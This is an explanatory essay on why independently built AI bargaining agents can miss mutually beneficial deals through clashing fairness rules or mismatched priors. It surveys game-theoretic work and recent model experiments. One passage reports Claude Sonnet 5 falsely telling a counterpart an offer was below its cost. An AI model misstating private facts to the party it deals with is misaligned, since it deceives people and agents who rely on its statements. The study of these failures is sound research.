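# Equilibrium and prior selection problems in bargaining between independently trained AI systems

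## How two well-designed AI systems can fail to reach a deal

An AI agent that bargains on someone's behalf can be competent, loyal and willing to compromise, and still miss a deal that would have benefited everyone. This can happen because the agents choose between possible agreements by different rules (the equilibrium selection problem) or because they start from different beliefs about each other (the prior selection problem). Both problems are most likely when different developers have built the agents without consulting one another. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

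Suppose a carmaker and a battery maker can earn $100 million from a joint venture, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate the split. Each company is its agent's *principal*, the party the agent acts for (a principal can also be a developer, a state or a single person). For simplicity, each agent demands a share only once, and both do so at the same time. Each company gets what its agent demanded unless the demands add up to more than $100 million, in which case the venture falls through and both get nothing.

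A *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Demands of 50 and 50 form an equilibrium because an agent that asked for more would prevent a deal, and one that asked for less would receive less. The same is true of 30 and 70, and of every other division of the full sum. Moving from no deal to any of these divisions is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Any division of the whole $100 million is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently is a *bargaining problem*.

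Suppose both developers try to build a reasonable agent. Each uses a *welfare function*, a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together, to pick one agreement as fair or best. The battery maker's developer picks a rule that favours equal shares. The carmaker has put up 70% of the capital, and its developer picks a rule that rewards contributions. The battery maker's agent asks for $50 million and the carmaker's asks for $70 million, so the venture fails. Neither agent made a mistake by its own standard, because each played its part in an equilibrium, but they were different equilibria. If the rules had been swapped, the agents would have asked for $30 million and $50 million, leaving $20 million unclaimed. Real agents could talk first, which helps, but if each treats its own rule as the test of an acceptable deal, talking will only reveal the disagreement.

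The problem with beliefs also requires private information. Suppose the carmaker's agent announces that a rival supplier has offered terms worth $60 million, so it will take no less than 65. The battery maker's agent cannot check this, and a bluffer would make the same announcement. The battery maker's agent can accept 35 or hold out for 50. Holding out loses the venture if the rival offer is real and gets 50 if it is not, because the carmaker then gives way. The better choice depends on the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has evidence. If it assigns probability p to the rival offer being real, holding out is worth 50(1 − p) on average, which is more than 35 whenever p is below 0.3. Suppose p is 0.1, but the carmaker's agent guessed it was 0.5 and so thought its demand was safe. The battery maker's agent holds out and the rival offer turns out to be real, so the carmaker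 gets 60 instead of 65 and the battery maker gets nothing instead of 35.

### Deployment as a game

Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) describes both problems for AI agents built by different developers. The equilibrium selection problem was already well known in game theory, but the prior selection problem had received less discussion. A "multipolar" world is one with several powerful AI developers, and Clifton treats the choice of which agent to deploy in it as a move in a game.

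The players are the principals, who all deploy their agents simultaneously. The agents then act for them for the rest of time. Principal i has a reward function rᵢ, which scores how well things are going. Clifton assumes that rᵢ captures exactly what the principal values and that the agent tries to maximise it. No developer can promise this today, but he makes the assumption to separate coordination failure from misalignment, in which an agent pursues goals that its principal does not share.

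Each agent is a learning algorithm σᵢ, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. One such algorithm would use its observations to estimate a model of the world, other agents included, and would then choose the course of action with the highest expected sum of future rewards under that model, counting later rewards for somewhat less. Write σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) for the whole set of algorithms and Vᵢ(σ) for the long-run reward that principal i can expect when the principals deploy that set. The strategies in this "learning game" are the algorithms and the payoffs are the Vᵢ. A *learning equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium among the algorithms: for every principal i and every alternative algorithm σ′ᵢ,

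Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's algorithms. No principal could do better by swapping in a different agent.

Clifton would like to guarantee that the agents principals deploy reach an outcome that is optimal under some suitable welfare function, so that every principal has reason to accept it. He would also like to guarantee that the agents form a learning equilibrium, because such an agreement enforces itself as long as each side expects the others to play their part. He also describes weaker guarantees that he thinks are more realistic, such as the agents being in equilibrium only according to their current models of the world, or only in high-stakes encounters.

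Two well-designed AI systems can fail to reach a deal because there are many equilibria they could play. The folk theorems show that in an endlessly repeated game, any profile of long-run average payoffs can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player can secure unilaterally, because the threat of long punishment deters deviation. A developer who has trained an agent to play an equilibrium strategy therefore knows little about how the agent will fare, since it can do arbitrarily badly against a strategy from another equilibrium. Agreeing on a welfare function reduces the number of candidate equilibria but may not leave only one, because several different sets of algorithms may maximise the same function.

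This difficulty does not arise in purely competitive two-player games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Designers can therefore make an agent for these games as strong as they like without considering who its opponent will be, which they cannot do in bargaining.

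Private information is another obstacle to these guarantees. When players are unsure of each other's goals or options, the standard solution concept is *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. Each player has a set of possible types, one for each thing its private information might be. A strategy specifies what every type would do, and in equilibrium each type does as well as it can on average over the types the others may have. To calculate that average, the theory assumes that all players share the same prior probabilities over types. Clifton argues that agents from different developers need not share a prior and may not even know each other's priors, though the assumption may be adequate for some economic models.

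Clifton argues that many priors may be reasonable for an agent with limited computing power whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Agreeing on a prior can therefore make sense, even though beliefs should normally follow evidence. Observation will not always bring two such agents' beliefs together. One obstacle, described in Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, is that several candidate models of the other agent can fit the same data.

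### Five causes of conflict

In March 2021 Clifton placed the two problems on a longer list. His overview of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale suffering that advanced AI might cause, gives five factors that can draw intelligent agents into conflict even when some agreement would leave all of them better off:

- uncertainty about the other side's resolve or ability to win a fight, together with an incentive to misrepresent one's own;
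- inability to make a *credible commitment* to an agreement, that is, to bind one's future actions in a way that the other side can verify or has reason to believe;
- noisy observation, which can lead an agent to punish a betrayal that never took place (Clifton mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false);
- incompatible commitments, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and neither will swerve;
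- lack of motivation to find mutually beneficial agreements, or an outright wish to harm others.

Missing or hostile motivation could be an alignment failure. Agents that serve their principals faithfully can still fall into any of the other four.

The equilibrium selection problem is a case of incompatible commitments. The agents in the joint venture made no explicit commitments, but an agent that accepts only deals that are acceptable under its welfare function has in effect committed itself to refusing the rest. The prior selection problem falls under uncertainty about the other side. Clifton adds that agents' incentive to hide private information makes it even harder to learn what another agent is like.

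Clifton wrote that "some very smart people disagree" with him about the likelihood of catastrophic conflict between AI systems, and the overview starts from the premise that this likelihood is worrying without arguing for it. He concedes that sufficiently intelligent agents will often foresee the waste and find a way to avoid it, but he worries about how AI development reaches that point. Early AI systems, even well-aligned ones, would face their own bargaining problem when designing their successors, and they could lock in habits that prevent agreement later. Competition might also move so fast that nobody has time to work on cooperation.

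### Not knowing one's partner

Rohin Shah, who wrote up Clifton's post for the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020, agreed that the problems were hard but preferred to describe them more plainly. He said that the best thing to do depends strongly on who your partner is, that you may not know who your partner is, and that if you are wrong you can do arbitrarily badly. When he made the same point in the comments under the post, Clifton agreed but added that principals who design AI agents can coordinate on the parts of the design that matter for bargaining, so that each agent knows what sort of partner it will meet. The principals would still generally have different goals, and would need threats of punishment to enforce their agreement.

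Shah answered that principals who can coordinate this closely might as well deploy one agent instead of two. If they must deploy two, they can give both the same priors and steer both to the same equilibrium. On this view, the selection problems arise only between agents that do not know whom they are facing. Clifton had already granted in his post that a single agent would remove the need for enforcement, but he thought it unclear how likely principals were to build one. Michael Dennis, another commenter, gave two reasons to want many agents. A world with one agent has a single point of failure, and it concentrates power in whoever controls that agent. He also doubted that principals could ever coordinate completely, since their agents might face far more situations than the principals can settle in advance. Two agents may therefore know a good deal about each other and still miscoordinate.

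Part of the exchange was about whether two agents can fully know each other, even in principle. Shah argued that agents A and B cannot both have precise probabilistic beliefs about each other, because A's beliefs would cover B's beliefs about A, and so A would have a belief about itself. Dennis answered that game theorists avoid this circularity by giving every agent beliefs over one shared set of possible worlds, where each world includes the contents of all the agents' memories. Clifton agreed that the theory can avoid it, and said the usual way is to specify a common prior, which somebody then has to choose.

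Shah's description is accurate but leaves open which agent should adapt, and knowing one's partner solves the problem only if that is also settled. If the battery maker's agent were certain that its counterpart would demand 70, its best reply would be to demand 30, and the venture would go ahead on the carmaker's terms. Every developer therefore has some reason to want its own agent to be known as stubborn, but two such agents would get nothing.

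### Agents that already bargain

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. The agents then posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods. Participants' fairness ratings for individual deals were near the middle of a scale that ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other.

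The haggling over an old folding bicycle illustrates how smoothly bargaining can go between two agents running on the same model, in this case Claude Opus 4.5. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's offered $55, the seller's suggested splitting the difference, and they closed at $65. When both bargainers regard the midpoint as a natural place to stop, they have almost no equilibrium selection problem.

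Every agent in the project was a Claude model, so it did not test agents from different developers. Anthropic did include a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two of the three extra comparison runs. Across all the runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. Those figures measure a gap in bargaining strength between two models from one company, not a disagreement over what counts as fair. The setting was also forgiving, because Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial and a seller whose talks broke down could try someone else. The number of completed deals also does not measure how many worthwhile deals the agents missed.

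*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) paired models from different developers: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In one of its games, three buyers and three sellers each name a price once, without discussion, and a matched pair trades only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. Some agents knew the exact values of all the buyers and costs of all the sellers, while others knew only how these ranked. In all six pairings of different models, the agents with exact figures did worse, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points of the largest total gain available.

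Copies of a single model had the same problem, some more severely. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains when it knew the rankings but only 64.1% when it knew everything, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so their prices more often failed to meet. With no hidden values to misjudge, these agents failed because their demands were incompatible, like the 50 and the 70. Sharing a developer therefore does not guarantee that agents will avoid this failure. However, the games were very small, and Erdogan and colleagues designed them to compare levels of information, so the results do not isolate the effect of mixing developers.

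Hammond and colleagues, including Clifton, discuss the selection problems under several headings in their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same objective, and "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal between agents whose objectives partly overlap. Conflict therefore includes a collapsed joint venture as well as a war. They cover incompatible strategies under miscoordination, principles for choosing an equilibrium under conflict, and bargaining under the heading of information asymmetries.

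In an experiment on incompatible strategies, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, so agreeing on a side beforehand would have been enough. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating.

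An AI agent that is unsure what the other side will accept must weigh the reward of a tougher demand against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both sides ask for too much. This failure comes from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not fix it by default. Developers also build and test their systems in isolation, so an agent with a sensible rule of fairness never meets one with a different rule in testing.

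## Choosing between fair agreements: the equilibrium selection problem

Fair-minded agents can clash even in a game with two choices per player. In *Bach or Stravinsky*, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the game uneven payoffs. If both players choose Bach (B), player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky (S), each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. This is a bargaining problem in which the two matching outcomes are the rival agreements.

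### Why repetition multiplies equilibria

Players who meet repeatedly have many more equilibria to choose from, as the folk theorems show. In this game, player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 4/3 against even the most hostile partner by choosing B with probability 1/3. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing B with probability 2/3.

If the players care enough about the future, the threat of being held down to these minimums can sustain any repeating pattern that gives both of them more. They could play B in every round, S in every round, or three rounds of B for every round of S, which gives them averages of 3.5 and 1.25. Even a pattern with a planned mismatch every fourth round can be an equilibrium, because playing B in the other three rounds still gives them averages of 3 and 0.75.

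If player 1 always plays B and player 2 always plays S, they are playing their parts in different equilibria, and each gets zero, less than it could have secured by choosing at random. Stastny and colleagues prove that such a failure can become permanent in a class of repeated games. Two agents can each follow a strategy that maximises a reasonable welfare function and still punish each other forever, because each treats the other's different plan as a betrayal.

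Clifton had warned that this could happen when two teams separately train populations of agents to behave fairly and the populations then meet. His example is a lopsided game of Chicken. If the players took turns swerving, their average payoffs would be 1.75 and 0.5. To get equal payoffs, they would have to play twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. Player 2 might also claim a larger share because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

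### Three rules, three answers

Both agents could aim for the fairest outcome, but in the uneven Bach or Stravinsky game three well-known welfare functions each favor a different one. The *utilitarian* rule adds up the players' payoffs. The *egalitarian* rule uses only the payoff of whoever does worse. The *Nash* rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the players' gains over their no-deal payoffs, which are zero here. Besides B and S, the players can toss a coin they both see and play B on heads and S on tails. The table gives each option's score, with the highest in each row in bold.

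| Rule | Both play B (4, 1) | Shared coin toss (3, 1.5) | Both play S (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | **5** | 4.5 | 4 |
| Egalitarian (minimum) | 1 | 1.5 | **2** |
| Nash (product) | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |

A utilitarian agent plays B and an egalitarian agent plays S, so when paired they get nothing in every round. A Nash agent that follows the coin would match either one only half the time. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, because developers have separately trained their agents on conflicting welfare functions.

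Argument is unlikely to settle which rule is right, because there are good reasons for each. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules compare one player's payoffs with another's, so their results depend on the units. Tripling the numbers on player 2's scale, for example, would change the matching outcomes to (4, 3) and (2, 6). The utilitarian rule would then select S, and the egalitarian rule would select playing B four-fifths of the time. The Nash rule would still select the even coin toss, because tripling one player's payoffs triples every product. However, the Nash rule can leave one player worse off when the group's options improve, which cannot happen under the egalitarian rule.

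The disagreement disappears in the symmetric version of the game, where the matching outcomes pay (3, 2) and (2, 3). Stastny and colleagues point out that every *impartial* rule, meaning one whose scores stay the same when the players swap places, selects a fair coin toss there. Impartiality also rules out some one-sided demands in asymmetric games. No impartial rule ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10), because swapping the players turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). But impartiality doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

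### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on learning agents in four small games. Two of the games have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid get the highest combined payoff if each leaves the other's coins alone. The other two games, the uneven Bach or Stravinsky game and an asymmetric Coin Game, are bargaining problems. In the latter, players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing so gives the highest combined payoff but benefits one player more. A more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin of its own.

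The agents learned by one of two methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent considers how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns, without being given a welfare function. With amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), the developer chooses a welfare function, and the agent learns one policy that maximises it and another that punishes its partner. The agent switches to the punishment policy when its partner stops cooperating. Stastny and colleagues then compared *self-play*, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training runs meet.

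When there was one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually did so in cross-play too. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell a little when both agents had the same welfare function and fell sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents failed in Bach or Stravinsky even though nobody had given them conflicting rules, because some training runs settled on one outcome and some on the other.

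It also mattered which player had which rule. In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues paired a utilitarian amTFT agent with one that disliked inequality. The pair scored 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, on a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best possible result under one of the rules. This is probably because each agent's rule favoured the other player in the successful pairing, so neither demanded anything the other would punish. Developers have more reason to choose rules that favour their own side, so the low-scoring pairing is more realistic. However, these were toy games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real bargainers seldom do.

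### Flexible agents and the price of flexibility

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The developer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one, chosen at random or by preference, and watches its partner. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set and follows the result. It punishes only when the partner's behaviour looks like real defection.

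Two such agents keep drawing rules from their sets until their draws match. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no rule in common. Making just one agent flexible also helped. In the asymmetric Coin Game, this raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent became flexible.

However, a partner can exploit a flexible agent. An agent that accepts both B and S will end up playing B with a partner that accepts only B. Suppose each developer can build either a flexible agent or a rigid one that insists on its own side's favourite. Ignoring the first few rounds of searching, two flexible agents settle on B or S with equal probability, for expected payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. If only player 1 is rigid, the payoffs are 4 and 1. If only player 2 is rigid, they are 2 and 2, and if both are rigid, both players get nothing.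 The choice of how flexible to be is therefore itself a game of Chicken, in which each developer wants a rigid agent if the other's is flexible and a flexible agent if the other's is rigid.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove this trade-off. If an agent reached efficient deals with all partners, whatever norm they favoured, each partner would have a reason to insist on its own favourite. To resist such pressure, the agent must sometimes let a deal fail. They add that the fear of failure gives developers some incentive to accept norms besides their favourite, though the strength of that incentive depends on how stubborn developers expect the other side to be.

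### Language models without a shared convention

A language model can play a game without being trained on it. It reads a description and reasons about what to do, so it might notice that a partner could see the situation differently. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well this reasoning works between independently developed agents that have not communicated beforehand.

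In the game Cat and Dog, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob, behind a wall, has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can instead end the game and take a point or less. The light could mean a cat or a dog, and either convention earns the full 10 points if both players use it. Since they cannot agree on one beforehand, Alice does best to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair 5 points.

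Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the light to mean a cat. It wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason for this choice, then justified it as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called that the natural convention. Gemini coordinated well with copies of itself, so a developer who tested it only in self-play would have missed the problem.

Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that could play both roles. In Cat and Dog, programs averaged 9.75 points when paired with themselves and −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, matching "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean the cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

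Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 both had high failure rates, ranging from 4% to 53%, in seven of nine tasks. Even 4% counts as high because the games are so simple that a robust agent should almost never fail. Each model played with copies of itself, so these rates do not measure the effect of pairing models from different developers.

More capable models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. When Hayler and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 to 0.9, as the model more often imagined a shared convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 improved with more effort. As Alice, it never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, while the older GPT-5.2 removed it in about three-quarters of its games. Two much smaller models,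 Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy.

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles to put in their agents' prompts. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid actions that rest on an arbitrary convention. A convention is arbitrary if an equivalent one would work just as well, or if two symmetric players could swap the roles it assigns. They tested the text on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination of the Alice and Bob roles, and every pair scored the safe 5 points in Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well.

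The same definition made agents too cautious in other games. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can establish a convention early and benefit from it afterwards. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the definition and exactly 50 with it, because they gave up points for the safe option every time. In a game where one player must cross a fragile bridge before the other, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as each agent waited for its partner to move. With the definition, the models' programs improved in only two games. An automated search then produced a shorter definition, which favours actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might plausibly have. Grok did better with it than with the handwritten one, but Hayler and colleagues say that neither version suits every coordination problem.

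The players in all these games want the same thing, so any shared convention works and a safe option disadvantages neither side more than the other. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players prefer different concerts, so a shared text would have to favour one of them or prescribe a compromise such as the coin toss. Developers could disagree about the text for the same reasons that their agents disagree about which concert to attend.

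### Language models with conflicting preferences

Some tests do include a conflict over which agreement to choose. An early one is a 2023 language-model benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy. *Welfare Diplomacy* shows that two players who border the same neutral province can have two efficient, peaceful equilibria, which differ in who gets the province.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open-weight Llama and Qwen models play Bach or Stravinsky (also called Battle of the Sexes). In eleven of the twelve pairings of different models, the players mostly settled on the first player's favourite outcome. The second player went along even though its prompt showed that the other outcome gave it a higher payoff. The chosen outcome was also listed first, so the models may simply have favoured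 the first option. Either way, the players avoided a clash by following an arbitrary cue, at one side's expense. When copies of the same model played each other and reasoned before choosing, the second player began to press for its own favourite, and coordination often got worse.

Copies of one model can struggle with this kind of conflict because they think alike. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told thirteen models that their partner was a copy and had each pair choose once, simultaneously. Many open-weight models did well when both players had to choose the same action and badly when they had to take different roles. In Battle of the Sexes, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the benchmark, which was the payoff in the least efficient symmetric equilibrium, while some smaller models scored far below it.

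Conflicting preferences are easier to handle if there is a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both sides. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players on a board assign disks to themselves or each other without talking. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models were matched against students' choices from an earlier experiment. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, had few disputes and played much like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much for itself but left the human side with 18.8 points on average instead of 32.0. More reasoning did not raise the payoffs.

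An equal split is an even more obvious focal point when the players are dividing money. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. When different models bargained with each other, their demands clustered between 32% and 51% of the total. Most pairs of demands in that range add up to less than the total, so these models would leave money unclaimed more often than they would fail to reach a deal. These pairings mostly used cheaper models, and the result is weak evidence about cases where the parties have contributed unequally or value the outcomes differently.

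Agents that can exchange offers rarely fail to reach a deal. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of buying and selling by language models, the models agreed easily, but Claude reached a fully efficient deal only 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 14.5%. Only about 8% of either model's deals were both efficient and reasonably equal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 98.9% of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba ended in agreement. The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark that allows for private information, and the delay used up 21–34% of the possible gains. Slow bargaining does not prove that the agents disagreed about fairness, because an agent can also hold out in the hope that the other side has misjudged its position.

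## Different beliefs about the other side: the prior selection problem

Agents that share a welfare function can still end up in conflict if one of them misjudges what the other believes. The formal definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium normally includes a common prior, which rules out this kind of mistake.

Chance draws every player's type, or private information, from a probability distribution P, and player i sees only its own type, tᵢ. Its strategy sᵢ gives an action for every type it might have. The strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action a,

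Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) ≥ Σ P(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t).

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, and both sums run over all the types the others might have. In words, no type of any player can expect to gain by switching to another action.

Under the *common prior assumption*, every player uses the same P. Players may still hold different beliefs, but only because they have seen different types, so each can work out what another player would believe given that player's type. This assumption is natural in a card game, where everyone knows what is in the deck. AI agents from different developers lack such shared knowledge. Each agent's expectations about strangers come from its own training, and the developers may not know what each other's training produced. Clifton adds that the agents may even model their encounter as two different games.

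### A threat based on a wrong guess

In Clifton's example, one agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and threatens serious harm if the target refuses. The threatener is either committed, meaning it has bound itself to carry out the threat, or uncommitted, meaning it is bluffing. The target cannot tell which.

Let g be the target's loss from giving in and h its larger loss if the threatener carries out the threat. Let q be the probability the target assigns to the threatener being committed. The target's expected loss from refusing is qh, so it gives in if qh > g, or q > g/h.

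Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for the threatener too. A threatener that is able to commit will therefore do so only if it expects the target to give in. It cannot see q and has to rely on an estimate, p, so it commits if p > g/h. If its estimate is too high, it may have bound itself to do something that neither side wants. This happens when

p > g/h > q.

If p = q, the threshold g/h cannot lie between them, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat. (When a credence exactly equals g/h, the target is indifferent, and the agents only need to expect the same choice.)

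Suppose the target loses 10 if it gives in and 50 if it refuses and the threat is carried out. Giving in is then better for the target only if its credence that the threat will be carried out is above 0.2. The threatener thinks this credence is 0.3, which would make the target's expected loss from refusing 15. It therefore expects the target to give in, and commits to the threat. The target's credence is actually 0.1, so its expected loss from refusing is only 5. It refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 50.

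A gap between p and q is harmless if both are on the same side of the threshold. If the threatener's estimate is too low, it may pass up a threat that would have worked, but no conflict follows. Conflict can occur even if both agents are right about how common committed threateners are. If one in ten is committed, the target's credence of 0.1 is correct, and the only mistake is the threatener's guess about that credence.

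The derivation assumes that bluffers (uncommitted threateners) make the same threat as committed threateners, so hearing it doesn't change the target's credence that the threatener is committed. Bluffers have a reason to make the threat because, in this example, they lose nothing if the target refuses. If only committed threateners made threats, every threat would prove commitment and the target would always give in. If bluffers threatened less often than committed threateners, q would have to be the target's credence after hearing the threat, and the agents could also disagree about how often bluffers make threats.

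A common prior prevents threats from being carried out, but it does not prevent extortion. If both priors are 0.3, the target pays 10 every time, even to bluffers. If both are 0.1, committing is not worthwhile. The target therefore benefits when both sides expect commitment to be rare, and the threatener benefits when both expect it to be common. Surrogate goals, one of the remedies in the next section, would redirect the threat at something harmless.

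### Why evidence may not settle the matter

Agents could try to correct their beliefs by watching each other, but behaviour often has several explanations. A model of another agent is *unidentifiable* if a rival model predicts exactly the same observations, because the two can't be told apart with any amount of data. In practice data are limited, so models with nearly identical predictions are also hard to tell apart. This is called weak identifiability.

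Clifton illustrates the prior selection problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder that has often rejected low offers may dislike unfair treatment, or it may be building a reputation that will bring better offers later.

In Clifton's model, the responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting such an offer reduces its utility by F because of resentment, and rejecting it brings an expected future benefit of I. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer s only if s is greater than F + I. In the fairness model, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05. In the reputation model, F is 0.05 and I is 0.15. Both models predict that the responder will accept anything above 0.2, so observing more games would not change the proposer's probabilities for the two models.

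Now the proposer meets this responder once, and both know there will be no later games. Only F matters, so the responder accepts anything above 0.15 under the fairness model and anything above 0.05 under the reputation model. If the proposer assigns 90% probability to the reputation model, an offer just above 0.05 earns it about 0.855 on average (0.9 × 0.95), while the safe offer, just above 0.15, earns about 0.85. The proposer therefore makes the low offer. If the fairness model is true, the responder rejects it and both get nothing.

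Clifton acknowledges that he chose the prior to produce this failure. With equal probabilities, the low offer would be worth only 0.475 and the proposer would play safe. The margin is also narrow, because the proposer plays safe whenever it assigns the reputation model a probability below about 89.5%. Still, watching more games of the same kind would never correct a proposer that started above that level.

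The prior selection problem is worse between strategic agents than in ordinary prediction. Each agent may be modelling how the other models it, which increases the number of explanations that fit the other's behaviour. Agents may also gain by being hard to read. A bluffer will try to act exactly like a committed threatener until the target refuses, so the target can get the most useful evidence only by refusing and risking that the threat is carried out.

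In a negotiation recorded by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 misstated private information. It was selling GPT-5.1 an item that cost Claude 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1, and each knew only its own figure. When GPT-5.1 offered 25, Claude replied that this was below its cost and asked for 34, although it noted in its private reasoning that the offer would give it a profit of 2.6. GPT-5.1 inferred that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a final offer of 26. Claude rejected it and gave up a profit of 3.6.

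The deal failed even though the prompts had given both agents the same prior, that costs and values were equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100. However, Erdogan and colleagues point out that one conversation cannot show that the false claim caused the failure or that Claude intended to deceive. Rejecting the final offer was also a mistake by Claude's own standard, since it had nothing to gain by refusing.

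### Can agents learn their way out?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have more chances to correct their beliefs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that under certain conditions such agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

Each agent in Kang's model starts with a prior over the other agents' strategies and updates it after every round. The prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it must not assign zero probability to anything that could happen in the game. For example, an agent certain that its partner would never retaliate could not sensibly update if the partner did. With a grain of truth, an agent's forecasts become accurate for the path that play takes, though perhaps not for situations that never arise. If each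 agent also eventually chooses a nearly best response to its forecasts, play comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays that close.

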